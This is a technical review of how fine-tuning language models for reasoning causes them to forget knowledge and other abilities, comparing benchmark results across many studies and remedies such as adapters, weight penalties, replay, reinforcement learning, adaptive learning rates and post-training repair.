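| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 37.63% | 32.34% | 25% |
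| HellaSwag | 61.64% | 50.80% | 25% |

The model probably kept some of its general knowledge, although *Selective Latent Thinking* concludes from the MMLU score that this knowledge is gone. The model lost 98% of its advantage over guessing on MMLU, but only 42% on the science questions and 30% on HellaSwag. If its general knowledge had disappeared, the science score should have fallen further. A model that always chose the same letter would also score about 25% on MMLU, whatever it knew. Another method, which compresses only some of the reasoning, lowered the MMLU score by 3.81 points.

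### Models that read images

Reasoning training can also affect abilities other than recalling facts. In *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested models that take images and text as input. On six benchmarks that require little reasoning, with tasks such as reading text in a picture or judging its visual quality, openly available reasoning models generally did worse than the models they were trained from.

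They then ran a more controlled test, training Qwen2.5-VL-7B by reinforcement learning on reasoning problems alone, without a penalty for drifting from the original model. Its score on LISA, which tests whether a model can mark the part of an image that a description refers to, fell from 65.13 to 57.58. However, its scores rose on seven of the nine benchmarks, including one made up of questions that blind people asked about their photographs (from 50.82 to 62.45). Its score on the ninth, which tests reading text in images, fell by less than a point.

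Answer formats also complicate these results. Vision-R1-7B, an openly available reasoning model, scored zero on AI2D, a set of multiple-choice questions about science diagrams. Guessing would have scored about 25%, so the scoring software almost certainly failed to recognize the model's answers.

### When the reasoning gets shorter

Forgetting may also depend on the stage of training. In *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning*, Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train several models on one of three subjects: programming, school mathematics or common-sense questions. As each model improved, its written reasoning grew longer, then became shorter while accuracy held steady. By the end, the models did nearly as well on the trained subject with reasoning turned off as with it on.

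Singh and colleagues also tested each model on the two subjects it had not trained on. Performance on those subjects began to fall quickly once the reasoning had reached its greatest length, and kept falling as the reasoning shortened. They suggest using the length of the reasoning to decide when to stop training.

Shorter reasoning may be a useful warning of forgetting, but this pattern doesn't show that it is the cause. The reasoning shortened as training went on, so the extra updates could have caused the losses instead. A result from Phan and colleagues supports this alternative. When they mixed general tasks into the reasoning data and adjusted the weight of each objective, the model's reasoning shrank to about 27 words per problem, compared with 67 for the model trained on reasoning alone. Yet the model trained on the mixture scored higher on LISA than the original model.

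Shorter reasoning, rather than lost knowledge, could also explain part of the decline on other subjects. If a model learns to write out less reasoning for mathematics and then does the same for programming, it may make mistakes that longer reasoning would have prevented.

### Recall with reasoning on and off

Most of the benchmarks above are multiple-choice, so they could miss a loss that would appear on a closed-book test, where the model must produce the answer from memory. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) points out that a fine-tuned model may still recognise a fact that it fails to recall.

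Reasoning models add a further complication, because writing out their reasoning before answering helps them recall facts. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) gave three such models general-knowledge questions, both normally and with their reasoning suppressed. The scoring allowed for small differences in wording.

| Model | TriviaQA, no reasoning | TriviaQA, reasoning | Natural Questions, no reasoning | Natural Questions, reasoning |
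|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45.2% | 60.1% | 24.6% | 30.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 41.4% | 55.1% | 23.1% | 28.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11.8% | 12.7% | 6.8% | 7.4% |

The questions in Natural Questions come from real Google searches, and few in either set require a chain of deductions, so it isn't obvious why reasoning would help. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied this with models whose reasoning can be switched on or off. They first replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the phrase "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on one set of difficult factual questions rose from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2%, and on another from 45.7% to 55.4%. Using the phrase only once helped less, so the gain came partly from the extra computation, not just from switching to reasoning mode.

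The content of the reasoning also mattered. Gekhman and colleagues extracted related facts from the model's reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest as context with reasoning turned off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning when they counted a question as solved if any of several attempts was right. Writing down related facts seems to help the model recall the answer, but answers were more likely to be wrong when the reasoning contained invented facts.

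A model might therefore lose some of its direct recall during reasoning training and make up for it by reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B gains 15 points on TriviaQA from reasoning, enough to conceal a considerable loss. The liberal arts scores could also hide such a loss, because Harmon and colleagues ran the MMLU questions without step-by-step reasoning for base models but with it for the trained models. QwQ's rise from 81.9% to 86.1% shows that it can answer more exam questions than before, but it may still have lost facts it could once recall directly. The comparison is fairer for models that started from instruction-tuned versions, because both versions reasoned.

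If fine-tuning stops a model from reasoning, its factual scores may fall even though its stored facts are intact, so a drop in scores can also overstate knowledge loss. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) found that fine-tuning Qwen3 models on chemistry questions could improve their chemistry scores while making them less likely to produce valid reasoning.

Reinforcement learning doesn't have to weaken direct recall. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for answering factual questions correctly without reasoning, then tested them on questions about other facts. Accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 21.4% to 34.1% in a 7-billion-parameter model and from 34.6% to 49.6% in a 72-billion-parameter one. Scores hardly changed on SimpleQA, a much harder set on which the models started at about 4%.

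The original models could already produce most of the newly correct answers, but with low probability. Given 256 attempts at a question, the original model could usually produce the facts that the trained model gave on its first attempt. Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question before training and found that training was more likely to fix a wrong answer if the right one had appeared more often. Training fixed about 84% of the questions with at least 65 correct samples, about 52% of those with 9 to 16, and only 6% to 13% of those with none. A closed-book score based on one answer per question therefore greatly understates what a model stores, before and after reasoning training.

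None of these three studies of recall compares the same model before and after it learned to reason, so they can't show how much knowledge the training removed. The drop in LLaMA-2's TriviaQA score after training on MetaMathQA comes closer to measuring this, but LLaMA-2 dates from 2023. A better test would ask the same closed-book questions before and after reasoning training, with reasoning on and off, and sample many answers to each question.

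### Why the results differ

The breadth of the training data seems to matter most. Four of the 7-billion-weight models in the first table started from the same version of Qwen2.5. OpenCodeReasoner, which was trained only on programming, forgot 17.7%, and the other three forgot between 7.7% and 12.6%. The two models that started from the Llama 3.1 base differ even more: R1-Distill-Llama forgot 9.3%, and OpenMath2 forgot 28.8%. DeepSeek trained R1-Distill-Llama on a mixture that included writing and factual questions, while OpenMath2 was trained only on mathematics. But OpenMath2 also had far more training examples, so breadth may not explain the whole difference. Among the models that accept images, Phan and colleagues found that MiMo-VL scored close to its earlier results. Its developers had used reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks.

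The amount of training has a less consistent effect. Models trained on a thousand examples forgot little, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's perception score dropped below its original level only after about 100 steps. But OpenThinker3 was trained on at least ten times as many examples as the first OpenThinker and forgot less. More examples may do little harm if they are varied or of better quality.

Larger models usually forgot less within the same family. The s1.1 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights forgot 7.7%, 5.3% and 3.9%. The larger models also knew more to begin with, so the difference is greater when forgetting is measured as a share of what each model knew (12%, 7% and 5%). But size does not reliably protect against forgetting. Thede and colleagues found no consistent effect of size in models trained on legal and medical material, and the 14-billion-weight OpenCodeReasoner forgot more than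 the 7-billion-weight s1.1.

The effect of the starting model is hard to isolate. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) says instruction-tuned models forget more easily than base models, and uses them as a demanding test for that reason. But among the 32-billion-weight models, those that started from an instruction-tuned version forgot less (between 2.6% and 3.9%) than those that started from a base model (5.4% and 6.0%). The base models also had different prompts, which could have added to their measured losses. The instruction-tuned models may also have had an advantage because their answer format changed less.

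### How far the BERT result still applies

BERT-base lost between 34% and 94% of the anchors, depending on the dataset and the objective. If we also express the newer results as a share of what each model knew beforehand, QwQ lost 7%, OpenCodeReasoner 7B lost 28%, and OpenMath2 lost 53%. The tests differ too much for a precise comparison, but most recent models clearly lose a much smaller share than BERT did. A large model trained on narrow data can still come close to BERT's losses.

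Narrow training therefore causes forgetting in newer models as it did in BERT, although BERT's training objective was narrow, while in newer models the data is mainly what is narrow. High scores on the trained task still don't guarantee that a model has kept its other abilities, as the image model's results on LISA show. Larger reasoning models tend to lose less, whereas BERT-large lost the most of the three BERT models under cloze-filling. Instruction tuning caused as much forgetting as training to reason, so there is also little support for the idea that learning to reason is harmful in itself.

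The BERT experiment used anchors close in meaning to the training data, where interference should be greatest. The newer studies have no equivalent, and their general benchmarks mostly test facts far from the training data. A model trained on school mathematics might still give the right date for the start of the French Revolution, but do worse on facts that resemble its word problems, such as how many players a cricket team has. That loss would barely change its score on an exam in 57 subjects.

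## What reduces the loss?

A remedy for forgetting is useful only if the model still learns the new skill, so tests should measure both how much old knowledge the remedy saves and how much it weakens the new skill. Apparently nobody has tried any of the remedies below on the BERT models that Yuan and colleagues trained. The evidence comes from other models, and much of it from tasks other than deduction.

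### Keeping the old weights

Yuan and colleagues propose adapters and prefixes as ways to teach BERT deduction without changing its pretrained weights, but they did not test either. An adapter is a small set of added weights, and training changes only these. In the most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), each large weight table *W* gets an addition, the product of two thin tables:

*W*(in use) = *W* + *BA*

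Many of BERT-base's tables have 768 rows and 768 columns, or 589,824 weights each. If *B* is 768 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 768, the adapter for such a table has only 12,288 weights. A prefix is a short sequence of trained lists of numbers that the model processes before every input, like a prompt that isn't made of words.

Either way, *W* is unchanged, so a developer can recover the original model, with all its facts, by removing *BA*. But the model that solves the reasoning problems uses *W* + *BA*, and it can forget like any other fine-tuned model. In the raven and penguin example, the model predicts "swim" for ravens whether training changes *d* directly or stores the same change, (−0.93, −0.70), in an adapter.

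Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, measured how much an adapter reduces forgetting. They taught two models facts about 200 invented authors, then retested them on four general benchmarks: MMLU, an instruction-following test, and two tests of common sense. The table gives accuracy on questions about the invented authors and the change in the benchmark scores, in percentage points.

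| Training method | Qwen3-4B: authors | Four benchmarks | MMLU | Llama-3-8B: authors | Four benchmarks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 53.5% | – | – | 52.8% | – | – |
| ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5% | −9.6 | −19.6 | 83.3% | −9.0 | −3.6 |
| LoRA adapter | 82.3% | −7.4 | −9.2 | 82.0% | −5.3 | −3.8 |
| penalty on weight changes | 83.5% | −5.4 | −14.3 | 82.8% | −6.4 | −3.9 |
| small learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 | −3.2 | 69.5% | −1.4 | +0.9 |
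| loss-adaptive learning rate | 83.3% | +0.1 | −0.8 | 84.3% | −1.2 | −2.6 |

With an adapter, the models learned almost as much about the authors and lost less on average. But Qwen still dropped 9 points on MMLU, and Llama dropped as much as it did without an adapter.

Adapters did better in *Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026), which covers two models and seven tasks, including medical exam questions and reading problems that test logic. LoRA avoided 86% of the damage that ordinary fine-tuning did to other benchmarks and kept 95% of ordinary fine-tuning's accuracy on the trained task. But ordinary fine-tuning also improved scores on many of the other benchmarks, and LoRA kept only 5% of those gains.

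An adapter would protect more knowledge if the model used it only for reasoning problems. This requires a way to tell reasoning problems from recall questions, but some questions require both. For example, when a Leap-of-Thought problem leaves out "A raven is a bird", the model has to recall that fact and deduce from it in the same pass, so the adapter has to be on during recall.

### Penalising changes to important weights

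Another approach lets every weight change but charges for the movement. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) charges most for the weights that mattered most to the old task:

*L* = *L*(new task) + Σ (*λ*/2) · *F*ᵢ · (*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ᵢ*)²

Here *θ*ᵢ is the current value of weight *i*, *θ*ᵢ* is its value before the new training, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. *F*ᵢ, the Fisher information, measures how sensitive the old answers are to that weight. Its estimate is the squared gradient of the log probability of the correct answer, averaged over examples of the old task.

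In the two-fact model, the summary for ravens is (1, 0), so the log probability of "fly" depends only on the first number in *d*, and the calculation gives *F* = (0.16, 0). A strong penalty holds that number near 0.4 and leaves the other free. Training on penguins can then lower the second number to −1.5, which makes the probability of "swim" 64% for penguins, while the probability of "fly" stays at 60% for ravens. Real models are not divided this cleanly, because most weights affect many facts.

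Wallat, Zhang and Anand (2023), in *The Effect of Masking Strategies on Knowledge Retention by Language Models*, tested EWC on factual knowledge. They trained T5-small, a model that writes out its answers, to fill in hidden words in 10,000 Wikipedia passages and then to answer questions about those passages without access to the text. They scored it on questions it had not trained on.

A model trained only on questions got 51.2% right. Training on the passages first raised this to 53.5% when the hidden words were random and to 56.1% when they were mostly names. Hiding names gives the model more practice at recalling facts. Still, Wallat and colleagues thought the gains were small for a model that had just trained on the answers, and suspected that training on the questions was making it forget them.

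Adding EWC to the question training improved scores by an average of 23.4% over the baseline, and alternating between passages and questions improved them by 26.8%. These are relative gains, corresponding to scores of roughly 63% and 65%. The question training had therefore been destroying or hiding much of what the model had learned from the passages. Neither method hurt the new skill, but that skill was recalling the old facts. Deduction from given premises doesn't reward such recall, so EWC might interfere more with learning it.

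Prashant and colleagues' simpler penalty, which treats all weights alike, roughly halved Qwen's average loss without reducing what the model learned (see the table above), but its MMLU score still fell by 14 points. Kaplan and colleagues found that penalising changes in a model's predictions preserved facts much better than penalising changes in its weights.

### Deduction training for a model with 70 billion weights

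*Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus* (2024) is the closest successor to the BERT experiment and also combines deduction with a weight penalty. Morishita, Morio and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion weights on 100,000 computer-generated problems. Each problem gives some facts and a hypothesis. The model writes up to eight logical steps and then labels the hypothesis as proved, disproved or unknown.

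The program fills the statements with random content from a vocabulary of about 100,000 words, so the model can rely only on their logical form. It also phrases each logical relation in many ways, because Yuan and colleagues, among others, had found that models trained on fixed wordings learn to react to those wordings. Some distractors resemble a needed premise with one condition changed, which teaches the model when a conclusion does not follow.

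Morishita and colleagues expected the many made-up facts in their training data to displace real ones, and they took two precautions. One was to compute no loss on the facts in the input, so that the model would not learn to produce them. This can't be enough on its own, since BERT's cloze-filling objective also left the input facts out of the loss, and BERT still forgot.

The other precaution was Recall Adam, a version of the Adam optimiser that pulls the weights back towards their pretrained values. It works much like EWC but uses the same coefficient for all weights instead of estimating a separate *F*ᵢ for each. Morishita and colleagues chose it because it doesn't require the pretraining data or changes to the model's design, and because it had already worked for BERT.

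| Benchmarks | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| logical reasoning | 42.8 | 52.2 | 57.4 | 66.1 |
| mathematics | 39.6 | 43.2 | 60.0 | 63.3 |
| MMLU | 65.3 | 65.5 | 78.7 | 79.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 35.8 | 36.4 | 50.7 | 54.4 |

Both models became much better at logic, and their scores on the two exams did not fall. The scores are averages, so gains from better reasoning could offset lost facts, and none of the 31 benchmarks tests general knowledge without giving answer options or a passage. But neither model showed a loss like BERT's.

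It is unclear how much of this is due to Recall Adam, because Morishita and colleagues trained without it on only one corpus, PARARULE-Plus. That corpus is an older set of problems with a vocabulary of at most 100 words. The table gives the results for the 8B model. BBH is a set of varied reasoning tasks, which the model had to work through in writing.

| Benchmarks | Before training | With Recall Adam | Without it |
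|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.3 | 65.3 | 64.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 35.8 | 35.3 | 34.0 |
| logical reasoning | 42.8 | 43.7 | 39.5 |
| mathematics | 39.6 | 39.2 | 29.1 |
| BBH, with three worked examples | 61.9 | 61.8 | 47.0 |
| BBH, without examples | 36.5 | 36.4 | 6.3 |

Morishita and colleagues' results suggest that the model mostly lost the habit of answering in the required format, though they conclude that the unfamiliar facts probably displaced its existing knowledge. MMLU, the broadest test of knowledge here, fell by less than half a point, while the scores that depend on written reasoning fell sharply. The BBH score fell by 83% without examples in the prompt but only 24% with them. The examples could show the model the required format, but they could hardly restore missing facts.

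In the same table, the model's scores barely changed with Recall Adam, even on logic. The penalty may have prevented the model from learning much, but Morishita and colleagues don't report how well the models solved new problems from the training corpora.

The unprotected 8B model kept nearly all its MMLU score, as did the 70B model (78.5 against 78.7), so the contrast with BERT probably has causes other than protection. These models are at least 70 times as large as BERT-base, and they were trained to write whole arguments instead of single nouns, for 390 steps rather than the thousands used for BERT.

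### Replaying old text

The most direct way to keep a model's old answers correct is to keep training on them. This is called replay or rehearsal, and the alternating training of T5-small was in effect replay. That result may overstate how well replay works, because the replayed passages contained the answers to the test questions, so the training was still teaching the model those answers as well as keeping it from forgetting them. Clavié and colleagues' result with ModernBERT calls for similar caution, since masked examples helped even when their labels were meaningless.

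Prashant and colleagues point out that developers can rarely replay a modern model's original training data, because the model's owners keep some or all of it private. BERT is an exception because most of its training text was English Wikipedia, so developers could mix masked Wikipedia sentences into the cloze-filling runs with very little extra work.

A model can also write its own replay data. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, mention two systems that do this, LAMOL and Self-Synthesized Rehearsal. A short calculation shows why it should work. If the original model *p*₀ produces the texts *y*, the average loss of the current model *p* on them is

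−Σ *p*₀(*y*) log *p*(*y*) = *H*(*p*₀) + KL(*p*₀, *p*)

The entropy *H*(*p*₀) is constant, so the only way to lower this loss is to stay close to the original model's predictions. Self-generated replay is therefore a sampled version of the self-distillation that Kaplan and colleagues used. At the start, the divergence and its gradient are both zero, so the replayed text doesn't pull the model back until training on the new task has begun to change it. Rare facts get the least protection, because a model left to write freely will seldom mention, for example, that fleas are parasitic insects.

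### Learning from the model's own answers

Reinforcement learning (RL) is usually on-policy, which means that the model trains on its own latest answers. For a question *x* and an answer *y*, its loss differs from that of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in two ways:

*L*(SFT) = −log *p*(*y* | *x*), where *y* comes from a person or another model

*L*(RL) = −*A* · log *p*(*y* | *x*), where *y* comes from the model being trained

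The advantage *A* is positive if *y* scores better than the model's other answers to the same question and negative if it scores worse.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5-3B with reinforcement learning and with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They trained dozens of versions with different settings and compared the best ones at equal scores on the new task. Reinforcement learning left the average on six older benchmarks nearly unchanged. SFT reached the same new scores only with substantial losses on the older benchmarks, and in mathematics even a small gain brought a substantial loss. The damage went beyond answer format, because the SFT model also represented ordinary Wikipedia paragraphs quite differently from the original model. On a measure of change in which texts the model treats as similar,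 where 1 means no change, the SFT model scored 0.56 and the reinforcement learning model scored 0.94.

One experiment looked for the cause of forgetting in a small network that could recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. The network was then trained further, on digits alone, to say whether each image showed an even or an odd digit. It could answer with any even digit for an even image and any odd digit for an odd one. One SFT version had to answer 0 for every even image and 1 for every odd one, while another used 0 and 4 for even images and 1 and 5 for odd ones. Reinforcement learning rewarded any correct answer.

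Across about 500 runs per method, the divergence between the original and the trained model, KL(*p*₀, *p*), measured on the *new* task, predicted how much the network forgot about clothing. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of the training method. The size of the weight changes explained between 34% and 58%, which may be why weight penalties reduce forgetting only moderately. In the language models, the same divergence explained 71%.

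In the decisive test, Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT with labels they had calculated to be fully correct while diverging as little as possible from the original model's predictions. The resulting model forgot less than one trained with reinforcement learning. This suggests that staying close to the original predictions protects old knowledge, and that reinforcement learning helps because it happens to stay close.

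They also trained the model on the chemistry questions with four objectives, to separate the effect of using its own answers from the effect of using wrong answers as negative examples.

| | Learns from correct answers only | Also learns from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers | 1–0 REINFORCE: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
| Answers from elsewhere | SFT: much forgetting | SimPO: much forgetting |

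The rows differ and the columns don't, so the source of the answers is what matters.

Suppose the original model gives 90% of its probability to answers that are correct, and only 5% to the particular one in the training data. If it drops its wrong answers and rescales the rest, it becomes fully correct with a divergence of −log 0.90, or about 0.1. If it learns to give the one listed answer every time, it is just as correct, but the divergence is −log 0.05, or 3.0. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards heads for the nearest correct solution, under conditions that real networks meet only roughly. (Their proof measures the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(*p*, *p*₀), which predicted forgetting almost as well in the digit experiment.)

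Cloze-filling has the same flaw as the arbitrary digit labels, because it counts only one of several suitable nouns as correct. In the perry example, the probability of "tree" fell from 52% to below 0.01%, and that drop alone adds more than 4 to the divergence. If the explanation also applies to BERT, the cloze-filling models should have diverged further than the MLM models on the reasoning prompts. Anyone with the trained weights could check this.

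### How fresh do the answers have to be?

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found the same advantage in four models from the Llama and Qwen families. The table shows the two larger ones. "Gained" is the improvement on the trained task, and "lost" is the average drop on the other tasks, both in percentage points. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target.

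| Model and trained task | SFT: gained | SFT: lost | RL: gained | RL: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

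Reinforcement learning caused almost no loss on the other tasks and usually taught the new task at least as well as supervised fine-tuning (SFT), except when the new task was following instructions. The other tasks include mathematics and refusing harmful requests, so the results don't measure only lost facts. Some of the SFT losses look like a collapse of ordinary behaviour. After SFT on Countdown, a number puzzle, the Llama model's win rate in a test of general conversation fell from 41.6% to zero, while after reinforcement learning it was 42.0%. Forgetting facts could not plausibly make a model lose every comparison, so it may have been treating every message as a number puzzle.

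Chen and colleagues ruled out two other explanations. Reinforcement learning usually penalizes divergence from the original model, but removing this penalty made little difference except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Models trained with a simpler algorithm, without GRPO's way of calculating the advantage, learned less but also forgot little.

Fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers did not prevent severe forgetting when the answers were collected only once, from the original model. Collecting new answers from the current model at the start of each pass through the data largely prevented it, and this takes much less computation than generating answers at every step.

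Shenfeld and colleagues' theory does not easily explain why the first method fails, because keeping only the original model's correct answers is how one obtains the nearest correct solution. The most likely explanation is that a finite sample is a poor substitute for the whole distribution. The model was trained on at most five answers per question, twice each, and could drift by memorising them. Fresh answers would expose that drift and partly correct it.

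Chen and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.52 between divergence and forgetting, a weaker link than Shenfeld and colleagues had found. A small Qwen model trained on its own old answers to MMLU questions had a divergence of 3.0 and lost 14.0 points on other tasks. After reinforcement learning on Countdown, the same model had a divergence of 34.9 but lost only 0.9 points. Divergence may therefore be useful for comparing methods on one task but not for comparing tasks.

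On-policy training also works only if the model sometimes gets the answer right. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, reinforcement learning too caused forgetting when the new behaviour was far from anything the model already did. This shouldn't be a problem for BERT, which often ranked the accepted answer among its top five before any training. One could sample a word for each blank and reward any answer the Wikidata records support, so "bird" would no longer count as a mistake.

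### Why finished models show less of a difference

Harmon and colleagues saw similar forgetting in finished reasoning models after SFT and after reinforcement learning. For example, QwQ, which learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning, forgot about as much as R1-Distill-Qwen, which started from the same base model but learned through SFT.

R1-Distill-Qwen probably forgot less than the model Shenfeld and colleagues trained largely because its training data was broader. Both were trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, but Shenfeld and colleagues used only mathematics solutions, and their model forgot a great deal. R1-Distill-Qwen also trained on writing and factual questions. With broad data, the training loss still covers many of the model's old predictions, much as it does with replay, so on-policy training has less forgetting to prevent. Size may matter too, since their model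 had 3 billion weights and R1-Distill-Qwen had 32 billion, although Shenfeld and colleagues found the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion.

The finished models also isolate each method less well, because developers often run SFT before reinforcement learning. A long training run can also move a model far from its starting point, even if each step changes it only slightly. Finally, both controlled studies started with instruction-tuned models and counted failures to follow instructions as forgetting. QwQ and R1-Distill-Qwen started as base models, which had much less instruction-following ability to lose.

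The controlled experiments are better evidence about the effect of the training signal because they hold the task and the starting model fixed. Still, for a developer with a broad collection of worked solutions, switching to reinforcement learning may do little more to preserve what the model already knew.

### Smaller steps when the loss is high

Lowering the learning rate reduces forgetting, but in Prashant and colleagues' comparison it also left the models far behind on the new facts. Their alternative, called FINCH, varies the rate during training. The reasoning behind it has three steps:

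1. One update can change an old answer's log probability by at most about the learning rate times the size of the gradient.
2. The size of the gradient is at most a constant times the square root of the current loss.
3. The forgetting in one step is therefore at most about *C* · *η* · √*L*, where *C* is a constant, *η* is the learning rate and *L* is the loss on the current batch.

A fixed rate makes this limit highest at the beginning, when the loss is high. FINCH keeps it level by setting

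*η* = *η*(base) / √*L*

up to a maximum, with *L* averaged over recent batches. A loss of 4 halves the base rate, and a loss of 0.25 doubles it.

When trained with FINCH on the invented authors, both models learned as much as with ordinary fine-tuning and kept nearly all their general abilities. Prashant and colleagues also trained them on chemistry questions and on instructions in Galician, a language they handled poorly. Over the six combinations of model and task, the models lost a total of 61.9 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 3.9 with FINCH, a reduction of 93%. The benefit for knowledge was less even. On MMLU, FINCH reduced the loss by almost 19 points for Qwen but only one point for Llama.

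FINCH has an advantage over methods that remove or shrink the loss on difficult words, such as that of Diao and colleagues. When those words carry the new knowledge, such methods can prevent forgetting by keeping the model from learning that knowledge. After training with one method that masks hard words, Qwen scored 53.8% on the authors test, compared with 53.5% before training.

However, the schedule could backfire with cloze-filling, where the loss ends up near 0.0001 and the formula gives a learning rate 100 times the base rate. The mathematics assumes plain gradient descent, in which tiny gradients still produce tiny steps. AdamW may take large steps even when gradients are tiny, so BERT's weights might keep changing at the maximum rate with nothing left to learn. Anyone trying FINCH on the BERT reasoners should probably stop training as soon as the task score levels off.

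### Repairing a model after training

If fine-tuning has already caused forgetting, a developer who still has the weights from before and after it can edit the difference between them. *Spectral Unforgetting* splits the change in each weight table with the singular value decomposition, as Palit and colleagues did, and keeps only the large pieces. The idea is that the large pieces carry the new task, while the many small ones are left over from thousands of noisy updates because training has no reason to remove them. For a square table, the cutoff is about 2.86 times their median size, a value that statisticians derived for separating a signal from random noise. The edit needs no data or further training.

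Abro and Tahir applied the repair to 14 fine-tuned models and tested each on nine other benchmarks. Fine-tuning had lowered 30 of the 126 scores by at least three points and raised 55. On average, the repair recovered 80.9% of the losses while keeping 73.1% of the gains and 97.3% of the accuracy on the trained task. Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights recovered nearly as much (76.3%) but kept only 55.8% of the gains. In the worst case, training on medical questions had cut a model's score in school mathematics from 93.0% to 1.1%, and the repair brought it back to about 82%.

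Only five of the 30 losses were on tests of knowledge, and nearly every method that Abro and Tahir compared could undo those, so the evidence is mostly about reasoning and following instructions. It also seems to conflict with Palit and colleagues' experiment, in which removing the *largest* piece of each change brought old facts back. Damage to knowledge and damage to reasoning may have different causes. A shift that many new examples share would end up in the large pieces and hide facts, while noise in the small pieces could disturb long chains of reasoning. If cloze-filling hides facts through a shared shift, Abro and Tahir's repair would preserve the part of the change that hides them.

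HyperRepair leaves the fine-tuned weights alone and adds a small network beside them, with about 0.13% as many weights. This network reads the model's internal lists of numbers and proposes a correction, *c*, to the last one, *h*:

*h*(repaired) = *h* + *g* · *c*

The gate *g* depends on the prompt and should be close to 1 for general questions and close to 0 for the specialised task, so that the model's answers on that task stay the same. Tang and colleagues train such networks for several fine-tuned models. They then train another network to generate a repair for a new model, based on how that model's responses to 150 general prompts differ from the original model's.

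The tests used models with 7 and 8 billion weights, fine-tuned with LoRA. In the main test, on six models specialised in subjects that were new to the generator, general scores reached 93.4% of the original models' average, and the models kept 99.5% of their specialised performance. However, the repair networks are trained on general questions with correct answers, so some of the improvement may be new learning rather than recovery. Because these models use adapters, a simpler baseline would be a gate that switches the adapter off for general questions. This would restore the original model's answers exactly, as long as the gate recognised the questions correctly.
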